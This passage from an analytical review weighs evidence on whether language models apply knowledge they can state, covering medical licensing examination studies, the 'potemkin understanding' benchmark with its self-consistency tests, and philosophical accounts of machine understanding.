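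In March and April 2026, Guo, Du and colleagues gave three models and two physicians 125 questions from China's qualifying examination for prenatal ultrasound screening (*Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, 2026). The physicians were an attending physician with five to eight years of experience in the field and a chief physician with more than fifteen. The examination includes clinical vignettes, which briefly describe a patient and ask one question, and case sequences, which ask several questions about one patient and add information along the way.

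| | Factual recall (21 questions) | Vignettes (20) | Case sequences (47) | Vignettes and sequences together (67) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 90% | 60% | 89% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 60% | 91% | 82% |
| Grok-4 | 95% | 70% | 96% | 88% |
| Attending physician | 90% | 65% | 77% | 73% |
| Chief physician | 90% | 95% | 94% | 94% |

Guo and colleagues call the models "knowledge giants, clinical apprentices", and the vignette column supports this description. All three models scored 25 to 30 points lower on vignettes than on recall, while the chief physician scored slightly higher. The physician's 19 correct answers also make it unlikely that faulty answer keys caused the models' drop.

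The attending physician's score, however, fell by almost as much as the models' scores. ChatGPT-5's gap was 5 points larger than the attending physician's, a difference of one vignette, and 35 points larger than the chief physician's. With only one physician at each level of experience, we cannot tell which comparison is more typical.

The examination also had only 20 vignettes. A score of 12 out of 20 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 78%, so ChatGPT-5's true accuracy on such questions could be close to its accuracy on the rest of the examination. Twelve of the 125 questions included ultrasound images, and the models scored between 58% and 75% on these questions. If several of them were vignettes, trouble with images may explain part of the drop.

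The case sequences are stronger evidence against the idea that models know medicine but cannot use it. They also describe patients, and they outnumber the vignettes by more than two to one, yet the models scored 89–96% on them. Guo and colleagues suggest that a sequence helps the model because each question directs it to one decision. A vignette mixes relevant and irrelevant details, which the model has to sort out. This explanation is plausible, and the difference resembles that between asking "Which bias does Ines show?" and asking only whether she is right. But the attending physician also did better on the sequences, so their questions may simply have been easier. Across all 67 case questions, the models' gaps shrink to between 7 and 10 points, and the attending physician's gap is 17.

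### Larger sets of questions

The largest collection shows a smaller and steadier gap. *MediQAl* (Bazoge, 2025) gathered 32,603 questions from French medical examinations and tested 14 models on part of them. OpenAI's o3, the best of the 14, correctly answered 74.8% of the single-answer "understanding" questions and 70.6% of the single-answer "reasoning" questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 69.1% and 63.8%. The test had more than 4,300 single-answer questions, so chance is unlikely to explain o3's 4-point gap.

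The gap was larger on questions with several right answers, where a model scored only if it chose exactly the right set. On these questions, o3 fell from 56.9% to 51.0% and GPT-4o from 46.5% to 37.4%. Misjudging one option in five makes the whole answer wrong, so a small drop in accuracy on each option can cause a large drop in the score.

Bazoge made the test harder by removing every multiple-choice question that any of three small models had answered correctly. This would tend to remove famous facts and textbook cases, but not necessarily in equal numbers. The measured gap is too small if the filter mainly made the recall questions harder, and too large if it mainly removed easy cases. The figures for o3 are therefore a poor guide to the examinations as a whole.

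*Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorted the questions in 11 existing tests in a similar way and found that both medical and general models scored lower on reasoning. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model trained for medicine, scored 56.9% on questions that mainly required knowledge and 44.8% on those that mainly required reasoning. In one of the reasoning questions, a mechanic becomes short of breath while repairing a neighbour's tractor. He is pale, sweating and wheezing, with contracted pupils, and the model has to identify the best treatment. The signs suggest pesticide poisoning, but the question never mentions a pesticide.

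This is a good scenario question by the standard used here. But some questions in the knowledge group also describe patients. One is about a four-year-old boy with an unusually high shoulder blade. It names his condition, Klippel-Feil syndrome, and asks which shoulder movement the condition is likely to limit most. Sorting questions by how much reasoning they require therefore produces different groups from sorting them by whether they describe a case.

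The labels are also uncertain. Thapa and colleagues trained a program to sort questions into "reasoning" and "knowledge" using labelled examples from another test, *MedXpertQA* (2025). When a medical expert independently labelled 100 of those examples, 79 of the labels matched. A simple formula using only the question's word count reached 72% accuracy. Much of the difference between "reasoning" and "knowledge" questions in these tests could therefore be length, which can cause errors by itself.

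Thapa and colleagues attribute the original labels to experts, but *MedXpertQA* reports that they came from GPT-4o. Reviewers later checked 490 of the text questions and rejected 28 labels, or about 6%. The independent expert disagreed with the labels much more often, which suggests that people accept many labels they would not have chosen themselves. Bazoge also used GPT-4o to label the French questions, and a manual check of 858 of those questions found that 8.4% of the labels were clearly wrong.

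The neurology test gives another reason for caution about these labels. Almomani and colleagues asked each model to answer the questions and sort them by Bloom level. GPT-4o's classifications agreed with the neurologists' only slightly better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.22). Random labeling errors would shrink the measured gaps in the French test, but a tendency to label long or difficult questions "reasoning" would widen them.

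In the largest 2026 study, *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 793 questions from Japan's licensing examinations of 2019 and 2025. Human examiners had classified the questions as general or clinical. They report that all four models did better on the general questions, although the difference was statistically significant only for Grok-4.

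Their figures contain an error that changes this result. The two examinations had 300 general and 493 clinical questions, but the combined percentages use totals of 293 and 497. The counts for each year add up correctly, and they give much smaller gaps:

| Model | Gap in the published percentages | Gap from the yearly counts | 2025 examination | 2019 examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 points | 0.5 | 2.8 | −1.7 |
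| Grok-4 | 4.8 points | 1.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.8 points | −1.2 | 1.7 | −4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.6 points | −1.4 | −0.8 | −2.1 |

With the correct totals, two models do very slightly better on factual questions than on scenario questions, and the other two do better on scenario questions. None of the four differences is large enough to rule out chance.

The Japanese government released the 2025 questions and answers after each model's training data ended, while the 2019 examination had been public for years. Three of the four models have a small gap on the 2025 examination, and three have a reversed gap on the 2019 one. We would expect this pattern if some models had seen the 2019 cases together with their answers. But the pattern rests on very few questions. GPT-5, for example, missed 3 general questions in 2025 and 7 in 2019.

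All four models scored above 95% overall on the Japanese examinations, which leaves little room for a large gap. Few of the errors came from misapplying medical knowledge. A physician and a medical student sorted 78 of them by cause. In 32, the model misread an image. In 31, it chose two or more options, always including the right one, when the instructions allowed only one. In the other 15, it chose the wrong action for a patient when several were reasonable.

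### Examinations without the usual gap

Researchers have also found no gap in neonatal resuscitation (reviving newborn babies), which consists largely of applying rules under pressure. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 in *Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers*. On an examination from a Chinese training workshop, ChatGPT-5 answered all 14 scenario questions correctly and 20 of the 24 others. On questions from the standard textbook, it answered 19 of 21 scenario questions correctly and 51 of the 54 others. DeepSeek-R1's scores were all between 90% and 93%, with no clear difference between scenario questions and the others.

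Across both tests combined, ChatGPT-5 scored 94% on scenarios and 91% on the other questions. The 95% margin of error on that difference is about 10 points, so a modest gap could still exist. Resuscitation may also be an unusually favourable subject for models, because it follows a published procedure with fixed steps and the models may have seen the textbook during training. The 135 health workers who took the workshop's examination after their training also did about as well on scenarios (92.1% correct) as on the rest (91.5%).

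GPT-5 was significantly better at reasoning than at recall on practice questions for a Chinese national examination in radiation oncology, the treatment of cancer with radiation. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 562 of these questions in *Knowledge localization is associated with higher performance of domestic large language models*. Two senior specialists classified the questions and agreed well (kappa 0.82).

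| Model | Recall (346 questions) | Clinical reasoning (216) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 81.0% | −9.6 points |
| Qwen 3 Max | 85.3% | 88.0% | −2.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.4% | 79.6% | 4.8 points |

Gemini's gap was in the usual direction but could easily be due to chance. Comparing the models is still informative because they answered the same questions. If the recall questions were simply harder, we would expect Gemini to do poorly on them too, so GPT-5 apparently lacked particular facts that Gemini had.

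Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-5's 140 wrong answers on the Chinese examination and could identify the cause of 76. Of these, 49 (64.5%) came from a conflict between Chinese and international standards. For instance, GPT-5 cited American statistics to state that head and neck tumours make up less than 5% of cancers, while the Chinese answer was 5–10%. For one type of testicular cancer, it recommended 40–45 units of radiation after surgery, while the Chinese textbook recommended 20–30. Translating the examination into English hardly changed GPT-5's score (76.2%, against 75.1% in Chinese), so language was not the main problem.

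These local facts could obscure the usual gap, in which recall scores are higher than reasoning scores. If all 49 conflicts occurred in recall questions, correcting them would raise GPT-5's recall score to 85.5%, about 4.5 points above its reasoning score. If the conflicts were spread across both groups in proportion to GPT-5's errors, reasoning would still be about 6 points ahead after correction. The result is good evidence that GPT-5 was missing local knowledge, but weaker evidence that it is better at using knowledge than at recalling it.

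In Cheverko and colleagues' meta-analysis of 207 scores, the combined accuracy of OpenAI's models rose from 59% for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to 82% for GPT-4 and 90% for the versions from GPT-4o to o1. By contrast, vignettes accounted for at most 3% of the variation, and their effect was not statistically significant.

This is evidence against a large penalty for vignettes across all examinations. An effect as large as the 23-point gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would probably have shown up, but a smaller one could have been missed because half of the studies used 31 questions or fewer. A score of 80% on 31 questions has a margin of error of about 14 points in either direction. The analysis also compared whole sets of questions, leaving out sets that mixed vignettes with direct questions. It covered basic biomedical subjects such as anatomy and biochemistry but excluded the clinical specialties,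 where vignettes are likely to be most difficult for a model.

### How much the questions explain

Six of these studies tested the same model, GPT-5, which makes it possible to see how much the gap depends on the examination. The margins in this table are approximate 95% margins of error:

| Examination | Recall or general questions | Scenario, clinical or higher-order questions | Gap in points |
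|---|---|---|---|
| Prenatal ultrasound, vignettes only (Guo and colleagues) | 19 of 21 | 12 of 20 | 30 ± 25 |
| Oral radiology (Takeshita, Kawazu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of generative artificial intelligence in oral and maxillofacial radiology*) | 109 of 141 | 5 of 8 | 15 ± 34 |
| Japanese licensing (Liu and colleagues) | 290 of 300 | 474 of 493 | 1 ± 3 |
| Neonatal resuscitation (Xu and colleagues) | 71 of 78 | 33 of 35 | −3 ± 10 |
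| Neurology (Almomani and colleagues) | 41 of 50 | 49 of 57 | −4 ± 14 |
| Chinese radiation oncology (Zhou and colleagues) | 247 of 346 | 175 of 216 | −10 ± 7 |

The largest gaps come from the tests with the fewest scenarios. Takeshita and colleagues used a Japanese specialist examination with 149 usable questions, of which 141 required only recall, 8 required interpretation, and none required problem-solving. GPT-5's apparent 15-point gap on that examination would have disappeared if it had answered one or two more interpretation questions correctly.

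The studies also used different settings. For example, Liu and colleagues turned on GPT-5's "thinking" mode, while Guo and colleagues did not ask for written reasoning. Even so, if the gap were a weakness specific to GPT-5, the results should be more consistent. The gap seems to depend on how well a set of questions matches what a particular model knows.

Question difficulty probably explains part of the gap. *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in the Polish State Specialization Examination* (Wojtas, Pak and Górski, 2026) tested five models on 240 questions in anaesthesiology and intensive care. The models scored 66.3% on questions that most physicians had missed and 87.4% on the others. In the Japanese licensing examinations, the four models scored 5 to 11 points lower on questions that students found difficult than on easy ones. This difference was much bigger than the one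 between general and clinical questions.

Suppose that 10% of an examination's recall questions and 40% of its scenario questions were hard by the Polish definition. A model that matched the Polish accuracies on hard and easy questions would score 85.3% on recall and 79.0% on scenarios, even if it had no special trouble with scenarios. This 6-point gap is larger than o3's gap on the French single-answer questions. Difficulty could not produce a 30-point gap in this way, because accuracy on the Polish hard and easy questions differed by only 21 points.

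However, some questions are hard for people because they require application. A candidate may know the treatment for pesticide poisoning but fail to connect it with the mechanic. If most candidates miss the question for that reason, calling it "difficult" only restates the gap. Difficulty is a separate explanation when it comes from obscure facts, long calculations or misleading wording, for example. The Polish scores do not show which of these sources made a question difficult. Difficulty for physicians and difficulty for models were also only modestly correlated, at about 0.36, so much of what made questions hard for the models did not make them hard for people.

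Missing facts are a stronger alternative explanation for the apparent gap. Leitão and colleagues blamed them for early ChatGPT's errors in Brazil, and Zhou and colleagues traced many of GPT-5's errors in China to them. For example, a model that has learned a different standard dose from the one in the answer key will get a vignette about a man with testicular cancer wrong however well it reasons, even though the question appears to test clinical reasoning. Specialist vignettes may depend on more such facts than simple recall questions do, in which case missing facts would look like a failure to apply knowledge.

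Sorting questions by type can't test this argument. To find out whether GPT-5 didn't know the Chinese dose or knew it but failed to use it, someone would have to ask for the dose directly and then ask about the patient. An ordinary examination rarely asks about the same fact twice, so a model can score equally well on both kinds of question and still miss scenarios whose facts it knows.

Xu and colleagues found that two examinations, one in Chinese and one in English, both asked how much fluid to give a newborn after a dose of epinephrine. DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly in all three attempts in Chinese and incorrectly in all three in English. ChatGPT-5 was right every time in English and wrong in two of three attempts in Chinese. The questions differed only in language and setting, but that was enough to make each model miss a fact it had answered correctly in the other examination. Either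 examination alone would have suggested that one model knew the fact and the other did not.

The prenatal examination would be a good place to apply this method deliberately. ChatGPT-5 missed eight of its vignettes, and for each one a specialist could write a direct question on each fact needed to answer it. Missing knowledge would explain the errors if ChatGPT-5 also missed some of those questions, but not if it answered them all correctly and still missed the vignettes on a second attempt.

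## The view that models define concepts they do not have

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define a set of concepts and then attempt tasks that required using them. The models nearly always defined the concepts correctly but failed many of the tasks. The researchers conclude that the models had only "potemkin understanding" of many concepts, a term they took from Potemkin villages, façades that look like real settlements.

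In their opening example, Mancoridis and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, and it correctly answered that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem whose third line, "Lies a lonely cat, sitting ___", was missing its last word. The other lines end in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the missing word has to rhyme with "out", as "about" does. GPT-4o chose "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no.

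The researchers' claim that no human would give this combination of answers is probably too strong. "Soft" nearly rhymes with "frost" and "lost", so GPT-4o may have rhymed the missing word with the wrong lines. A person in a hurry could make the same mistake and would also admit it when asked. To distinguish a slip from a missing concept, the researchers needed many more examples and an account of what a correct definition proves.

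### What a correct definition proves

In this framework, a concept is a set of rules for sorting things. "Haiku" is a concept because its rules separate haikus from other poems, whereas Lincoln's year of birth is only a fact.

Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that labels each text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). Exactly one interpretation, f∗, is correct. Fₕ is the set of every interpretation a human might have, which consists of f∗ and all the ways people misunderstand the concept.

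Nobody can compare f with f∗ on every text. Short tests work for people anyway, the researchers argue, because people misunderstand things in a small number of regular ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Here is a toy version with four texts:

| | The definition "5-7-5" | A 5-7-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem | A 2-7-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
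| Correct interpretation, f∗ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person who believes in 5-8-5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A language model | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts that only a person with the correct interpretation gets entirely right. In symbols, if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f∗(x) for every x in S, then f = f∗. If the first two rows of the table were the only interpretations people had, the definition would be a keystone set by itself, because the person with the mistaken interpretation gets it wrong.

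The model in the table gets the definition right too, but it accepts a poem whose first line has two syllables. It has potemkin understanding because its interpretation agrees with f∗ on a keystone but differs from f∗ on at least one other text. The researchers call each text on which the two differ, here the last poem, a potemkin.

The case against using human tests on models takes three steps:

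1. A person's interpretation belongs to Fₕ. If it agrees with f∗ on a keystone, it must be f∗, so the person understands the concept.
2. A model's interpretation belongs to Fₗ, the set of interpretations that a language model might have. If Fₗ = Fₕ, the same reasoning applies to models.
3. If Fₗ contains interpretations that no human has, the definition of a keystone places no limits on them. Some may agree with f∗ on the keystone and differ elsewhere.

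Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that human tests are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts as people do. Their proof shows that this condition is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. A test could also work for a model with very strange misunderstandings, as long as some question on it exposed each of them. For example, adding the 2-7-5 poem to the test would catch the model in the table. Such questions are hard to choose in practice because nobody has a list of language models' misunderstandings comparable to what teachers have learned over many years about how pupils go wrong.

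Even if this argument is right, a model that gets 95% of a sample of exam questions right should get about 95% of similar questions right, however it interprets the concepts. The score can't guarantee success on a different kind of task, such as treating a patient, and people usually care about the score because of those other tasks.

### Thirty-two concepts and three kinds of task

The framework shows that potemkins are possible. To find out how common they are, the researchers chose 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. They tested Llama 3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. Each model defined all 32 concepts. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 211 (94.2%).

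The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

- **Classification:** decide whether an example is a true instance of the concept. Some of the poems came from competitions held after the models' training had ended. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists voted on whether each post showed a given bias.
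- **Generation:** write an example that meets extra conditions. For a literary technique, the example might have to be about friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity".
- **Editing:** change an example so that it becomes, or stops being, an instance of the concept.

The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model fails among concepts it has defined correctly. For classification, the researchers double this share to allow for guessing. The overall rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. (The version in the conference proceedings prints 0.44 for classification, but the seven models' rates in the same table average 0.55.)

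Only the classification rate needs halving to recover the plain error rate. According to the paper's caption, the researchers doubled only that column, and the figures support this. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL both have a rate of 1.00 for generating game theory examples, with a standard error of zero, which makes sense if they failed every task. If 1.00 were a doubled figure, they would have failed half the tasks, and the standard error could not be zero.

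The plain error rates are therefore about 28%, 40% and 40%. Models judged about 72% of the classification examples correctly, though a rate of 0.55 can easily suggest that they were wrong more often than right. Doubling the classification error rate is still a fair correction for guessing.

The averages also hide large differences between subjects. Averaging the seven models' published rates within each subject gives:

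| | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Game theory | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Psychological biases | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

A model without a concept should have trouble with every use of it, but the models were worst at classifying biases and best at writing examples of them. In game theory the order was reversed. Claude 3.5 was the most extreme case. It misjudged 31% of the posts on psychological biases (a classification rate of 0.62), yet the psychologists accepted every example and edit it produced for the biases it had defined correctly. Each example had to show two biases and avoid a third, so it is hard to believe that Claude lacked all these concepts.

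Features of the tasks may explain much of the pattern. One generation task in game theory required a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and a set number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can gain unless another loses. A model may know what Pareto optimality is and still fail to construct such a table, much as someone can explain a procedure without being able to execute it.

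The Reddit posts have a different weakness, because whether a worried writer is "catastrophizing" is partly a matter of opinion. The correct answer is whatever at least two of three psychologists chose. If 10% of these labels were wrong, a model with perfect understanding would have a potemkin rate of 0.20, because errors in the answer key are doubled too. The psychologists also saw a definition of the bias, while the question to the models only named it.

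Even so, the Reddit task is the one most like the story about Ines, and an error rate of about 35% is too high to blame on a few bad labels. These errors also can't come from failing to notice that a concept is relevant, since all three tasks name the concept. So at least sometimes, the models could define a concept and were given its name, but still could not tell whether it fitted a case.

Written reasoning did not reliably help. DeepSeek-R1, a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained to reason at length before answering, had a lower rate than V3 on classification (0.47 against 0.57), about the same rate on generation, and a higher rate on editing (0.52 against 0.36). Four fifths of the editing tasks came from game theory, so the editing figures are weak evidence about the other two subjects.

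### Do models contradict themselves?

A model that fails these tasks might have a wrong but consistent idea of a concept, like the person who thinks haikus follow a 5-8-5 pattern, or it might have no stable idea at all. To find out which, the researchers had the same seven models, plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, judge their own work.

Each model wrote five examples and five non-examples of every concept. In a separate prompt, it then classified each one as an example or a non-example. If a model offers "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme, which is a near rhyme, and later classifies the pair as a non-example, it has contradicted itself, whatever the right answer is. The incoherence score is the share of such contradictions, doubled so that 1 means no better than chance. The average score was 0.22, so models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time.

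The second procedure is more general and needs no human graders. It starts from a question in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. If the model answers correctly, it writes five more questions about the same concept, answers them, and grades its own answers in a new prompt. It also adds a subtle mistake to each answer and grades the altered version, a check meant to catch models that approve everything. The potemkin rate is again twice the share of grades that differ from what they should be. It averaged 0.62, so 31% of the grades were wrong.

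| Model | Potemkin rate, generation | Incoherence | Potemkin rate, self-grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| o1-mini | – | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| o3-mini | – | 0.03 | 0.66 |

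The paper's abstract attributes the failures partly to "deeper internal incoherence in concept representations". That explanation fits Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, which contradicted themselves about 30% of the time. The other seven models did so in only 5 or 6% of cases on average, far too rarely to explain their failures on the benchmark. Qwen2-VL, for example, failed 62% of the generation tasks but contradicted itself in about 6% of cases. It must have had consistent misconceptions, or trouble with the extra conditions in the generation tasks, which the incoherence test left out.

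The two self-checks also disagree. Both measure how often a model rejects its own work, so a model that does badly on one should tend to do badly on the other, but the correlation across these nine models is about −0.5. With so few models that could be chance, but it does not support the idea that both procedures measure the same defect.

#### Why the researchers call 0.62 a lower bound

When a model marks its own answer as wrong, it has made a mistake about the concept, because either the answer or the grade is wrong. When it approves a wrong answer, it has also made a mistake, but the procedure counts this as agreement. The true number of failures should therefore be at least as high as the number of disagreements.

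Mancoridis and colleagues illustrate this with Claude Sonnet 4, which correctly identified a pair of relatives as second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people at a family reunion. One person's father and the other's mother had grandfathers who were brothers. Claude correctly answered that the two people are third cousins, but later misjudged the relationship when it graded this answer as incorrect.

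The deliberately spoiled answers weaken the argument. A model could answer every question correctly and approve 95% of its correct answers, but overlook 57% of the subtle mistakes it had planted. Its error rate would be (5% + 57%)/2 = 31%, and its potemkin rate would be twice that, 0.62, which is the published average. That rate would mostly reflect poor proofreading, even though the model got every question about the concept right. A model that approved everything would have a rate of 1. The published rates combine correct and spoiled answers, so readers cannot tell how much of the 0.62 comes from overlooked mistakes.

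Even the errors that the argument does cover don't necessarily show misunderstanding. Someone who knows what a third cousin is may still miscount a generation. Calling each mistake a misunderstanding requires the further assumption that understanding rules out mistakes, which the framework makes. By its formal definition, an interpretation that differs from f∗ on a single text out of millions is not f∗, so one mistake is enough for potemkin understanding.

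Applying this standard to people undermines the framework. A reader may understand haikus but miscount the syllables in one poem out of twenty. That reader's interpretation agrees with f∗ on the definition but differs from it elsewhere. Because the reader is human, the interpretation belongs to Fₕ, so the definition is no longer a keystone, and the framework works only for people who never make such mistakes.

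A more lenient version would permit errors up to the rate found among people who understand the concept. It would also repeat each question several times, because slips tend to be intermittent, while a misconception produces the same wrong answer repeatedly. The function f cannot represent this distinction because it gives every text one fixed value, whereas a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions.

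### Memorised definitions and the missing human scores

The most obvious objection is that people memorise definitions too. The haiku table could include a pupil who has learned "5-7-5" by heart but accepts any poem with three lines. Because this pupil gets the definition right without understanding haikus, the definition is no longer a keystone. The 5-8-5 poem becomes one, because both mistaken people accept it and someone who understands haikus rejects it. If such pupils exist, and most teachers have met some, then a correct definition is weaker evidence of a person's understanding than the researchers assume. A model that defines a haiku but fails to recognise one might then be making an ordinary human mistake.

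Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate part of this. They concede that we might not trust a student who recites the quadratic formula until we have seen the student use it a few times. They therefore simulated stricter keystones, which required a correct definition and k correct classifications. They counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten further classification questions. Among models that did better than chance, they report that the average score on this measure rose from 0.19 with no classifications in the keystone to 0.40 with four.

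They describe the improvement as modest, and for a true keystone the score should be close to 1. But the measure is strict. If it requires all ten answers to be right, as the wording suggests, a model that gets 91% of questions right will pass only about 40% of the time (0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.39), and a person who gets 95% right will pass about 60% of the time. If a tenth of the answer key were wrong, even someone who understood the concept perfectly would pass only about 35% of the time. A score of 0.40 is therefore compatible with fairly good use of a concept, and doubling the score by asking four extra questions is a substantial gain.

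The researchers also consider whether their tasks are so hard that people would fail them too. They answer with a collection of errors that people who understand the concepts would not make, and some of these are convincing. GPT-4o explained that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, then proposed 4 as the missing side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. It correctly defined a haiku, then completed a first line that read "___ man" with "Old", which gives the line two syllables instead of five. It also said there were an uncle and a nephew in a family of three siblings, their mother and one sibling's wife.

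These examples are too easy for difficulty alone to explain the errors. But the researchers picked them because they look unlike human mistakes, so they show that such errors happen but not how often. The benchmark's average task was harder. Many people who can define Pareto optimality would struggle to build the three-by-three payoff table, and psychologists who know what naive cynicism is may disagree about a stranger's Reddit post.

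The study includes no human scores, which would settle much of this. If economics students who had just defined the concepts correctly failed 60% of the game theory generation tasks, the models' 71% failure rate would be unremarkable, but if the students failed only 10%, the gap would be strong evidence of a real difference. Showing that models fail in non-human ways also requires knowing which errors people make.

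The human rate may not be near zero, since most of Gick and Holyoak's students who got no hint remembered the fortress story but did not use it. However, the potemkin tasks name the concept, so the students' failure rate isn't directly comparable to the rate on those tasks.

### What does having a concept require?

Better data would show how often models fail to use concepts they can define, but would not by itself settle whether they have those concepts. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) divide accounts of understanding into two main families. On a model-based account, understanding depends on what is inside a system, such as an accurate representation (the "model" in the name) of how one thing depends on another. On an ability-based account, understanding consists of what the system can do, such as recognising new instances or answering questions about what would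 happen if something changed. Either account can add requirements about how the system acquired its knowledge or whether it has subjective experience.

They illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP finds the answer in a table of measurements and gets 83% of the test questions right. EQUATION calculates the distance from d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time, and gets 76% right because the formula ignores air resistance. The example raises the question of which program understands falling objects better.

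A model-based account favours EQUATION, which contains the relationship between time and distance. An ability-based account favours LOOK-UP if ability is measured only by the test score, but the measure can also include how well a program handles new cases. Only EQUATION can give an answer for a time that is missing from the table.

A memorised definition is much like an entry in LOOK-UP's table, in that it gives the right answer to one question but doesn't help with others. Scenario questions correspond to the times missing from the table, so on either account they test understanding better than definitions do. The two accounts differ on how to interpret a failure.

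On an ability-based account, failing to use a concept is at least partly a failure to understand it, so understanding comes in degrees and varies with the task. Claude 3.5 understood psychological biases well enough to write examples that experts accepted, but less well when it had to recognise them in other people's posts. Asking whether it "has" the concept of the sunk cost fallacy is therefore too coarse, and Chen and colleagues recommend specifying which system is supposed to understand what.

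On a model-based account, a wrong answer is only indirect evidence that a model lacks a concept, because the right representation may be present while something else prevents the model from using it. For example, Park, Pyun and Jo trained a probe on a small Qwen model and recovered correct answers that the model did not give. Mancoridis and colleagues did not look inside any model. Their function f describes only answers, so their definition of potemkin understanding is ability-based. But their conclusion about incoherent concept representations is model-based, so their evidence for it is weaker.

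Representing a concept may not be enough for understanding it either. Chen and colleagues mention a person who keeps misapplying Newton's law of gravitation even though a brain scan shows that the law is stored in their brain. Many of us would hesitate to say that this person understands the law. If the same is true of language models, finding a concept with a probe would not refute the potemkin view. It would mean that the concept is stored but not usable, rather than missing, which matters to anyone trying to fix the problem.

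Researchers have found both accurate and inaccurate internal models in systems that perform well. Chen and colleagues describe a language model trained on legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes could recover the state of the board from its activations. Another system, trained on taxi routes, predicted routes well, but its predictions implied a street map with impossible streets. The taxi system is probably the clearest analogue to a potemkin, because its ordinary answers were good even though the map behind them was incoherent.

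Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, warns against the opposite mistake of setting a standard that no performance could meet. Critics who call every correct answer "mere mimicry" make their view impossible to refute. Gilestro compares them to Thomas Jefferson, who dismissed the accomplished poetry of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman, as imitation. Gilestro argues that standards for intelligence should be open to refutation and the same for every kind of mind.

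The potemkin tests meet the first of these demands, since a model could pass them. They meet the second less well. The researchers accept a correct definition as proof that a person understands a concept, but require a model to define the concept and then use it. Their reason is that models may misunderstand in ways people don't. But the tests are supposed to establish this, so without human scores the argument risks being circular.

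Gilestro also points out that language models are far smaller than their training data, so they cannot be look-up tables for everything they have read. This is a good argument against treating a whole model as LOOK-UP, but it is weaker when applied to a single definition, because a model that has compressed most of its training data could still have memorised a sentence that appears in thousands of textbooks.

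### Evidence from 2026 models

The seven models in the benchmark came out in 2024 or early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated it with 2026 models. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) is a partial substitute. It tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on imaginary worlds with their own physical rules, which no model could have memorised. Each trial had four stages. In the first three, the model had to work out and state the rules, rewrite them in a form it could use, and predict what would happen in new scenarios. Each model had five trials.

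Counting all four stages, Claude passed three trials, GPT-5.5 two and Gemini one. The failures came in different places:

| | Stated the rules correctly | Rewrote them correctly | Passed the scenario stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

In its two failures, Claude stated a rule correctly and then dropped or distorted it in the rewrite. This resembles a potemkin, where a model states rules it cannot use, but Claude went on to predict the scenarios correctly in both trials. Gemini showed the reverse of a potemkin in three of the four trials where it failed to state the rules properly, because it still passed the scenario stage.

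In the 11 trials where a model stated the rules correctly, it never failed the scenario stage, although with so few trials the true failure rate in such cases could be as high as 24%. This is evidence against the idea that current models can state rules but not use them. It doesn't show whether they would think of the right rule unprompted, because the models in these trials had just worked out the rules for themselves, whereas a model that reads about Ines has to find the rule among everything it learned in training.

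## The view that the scenario does not bring the knowledge to mind

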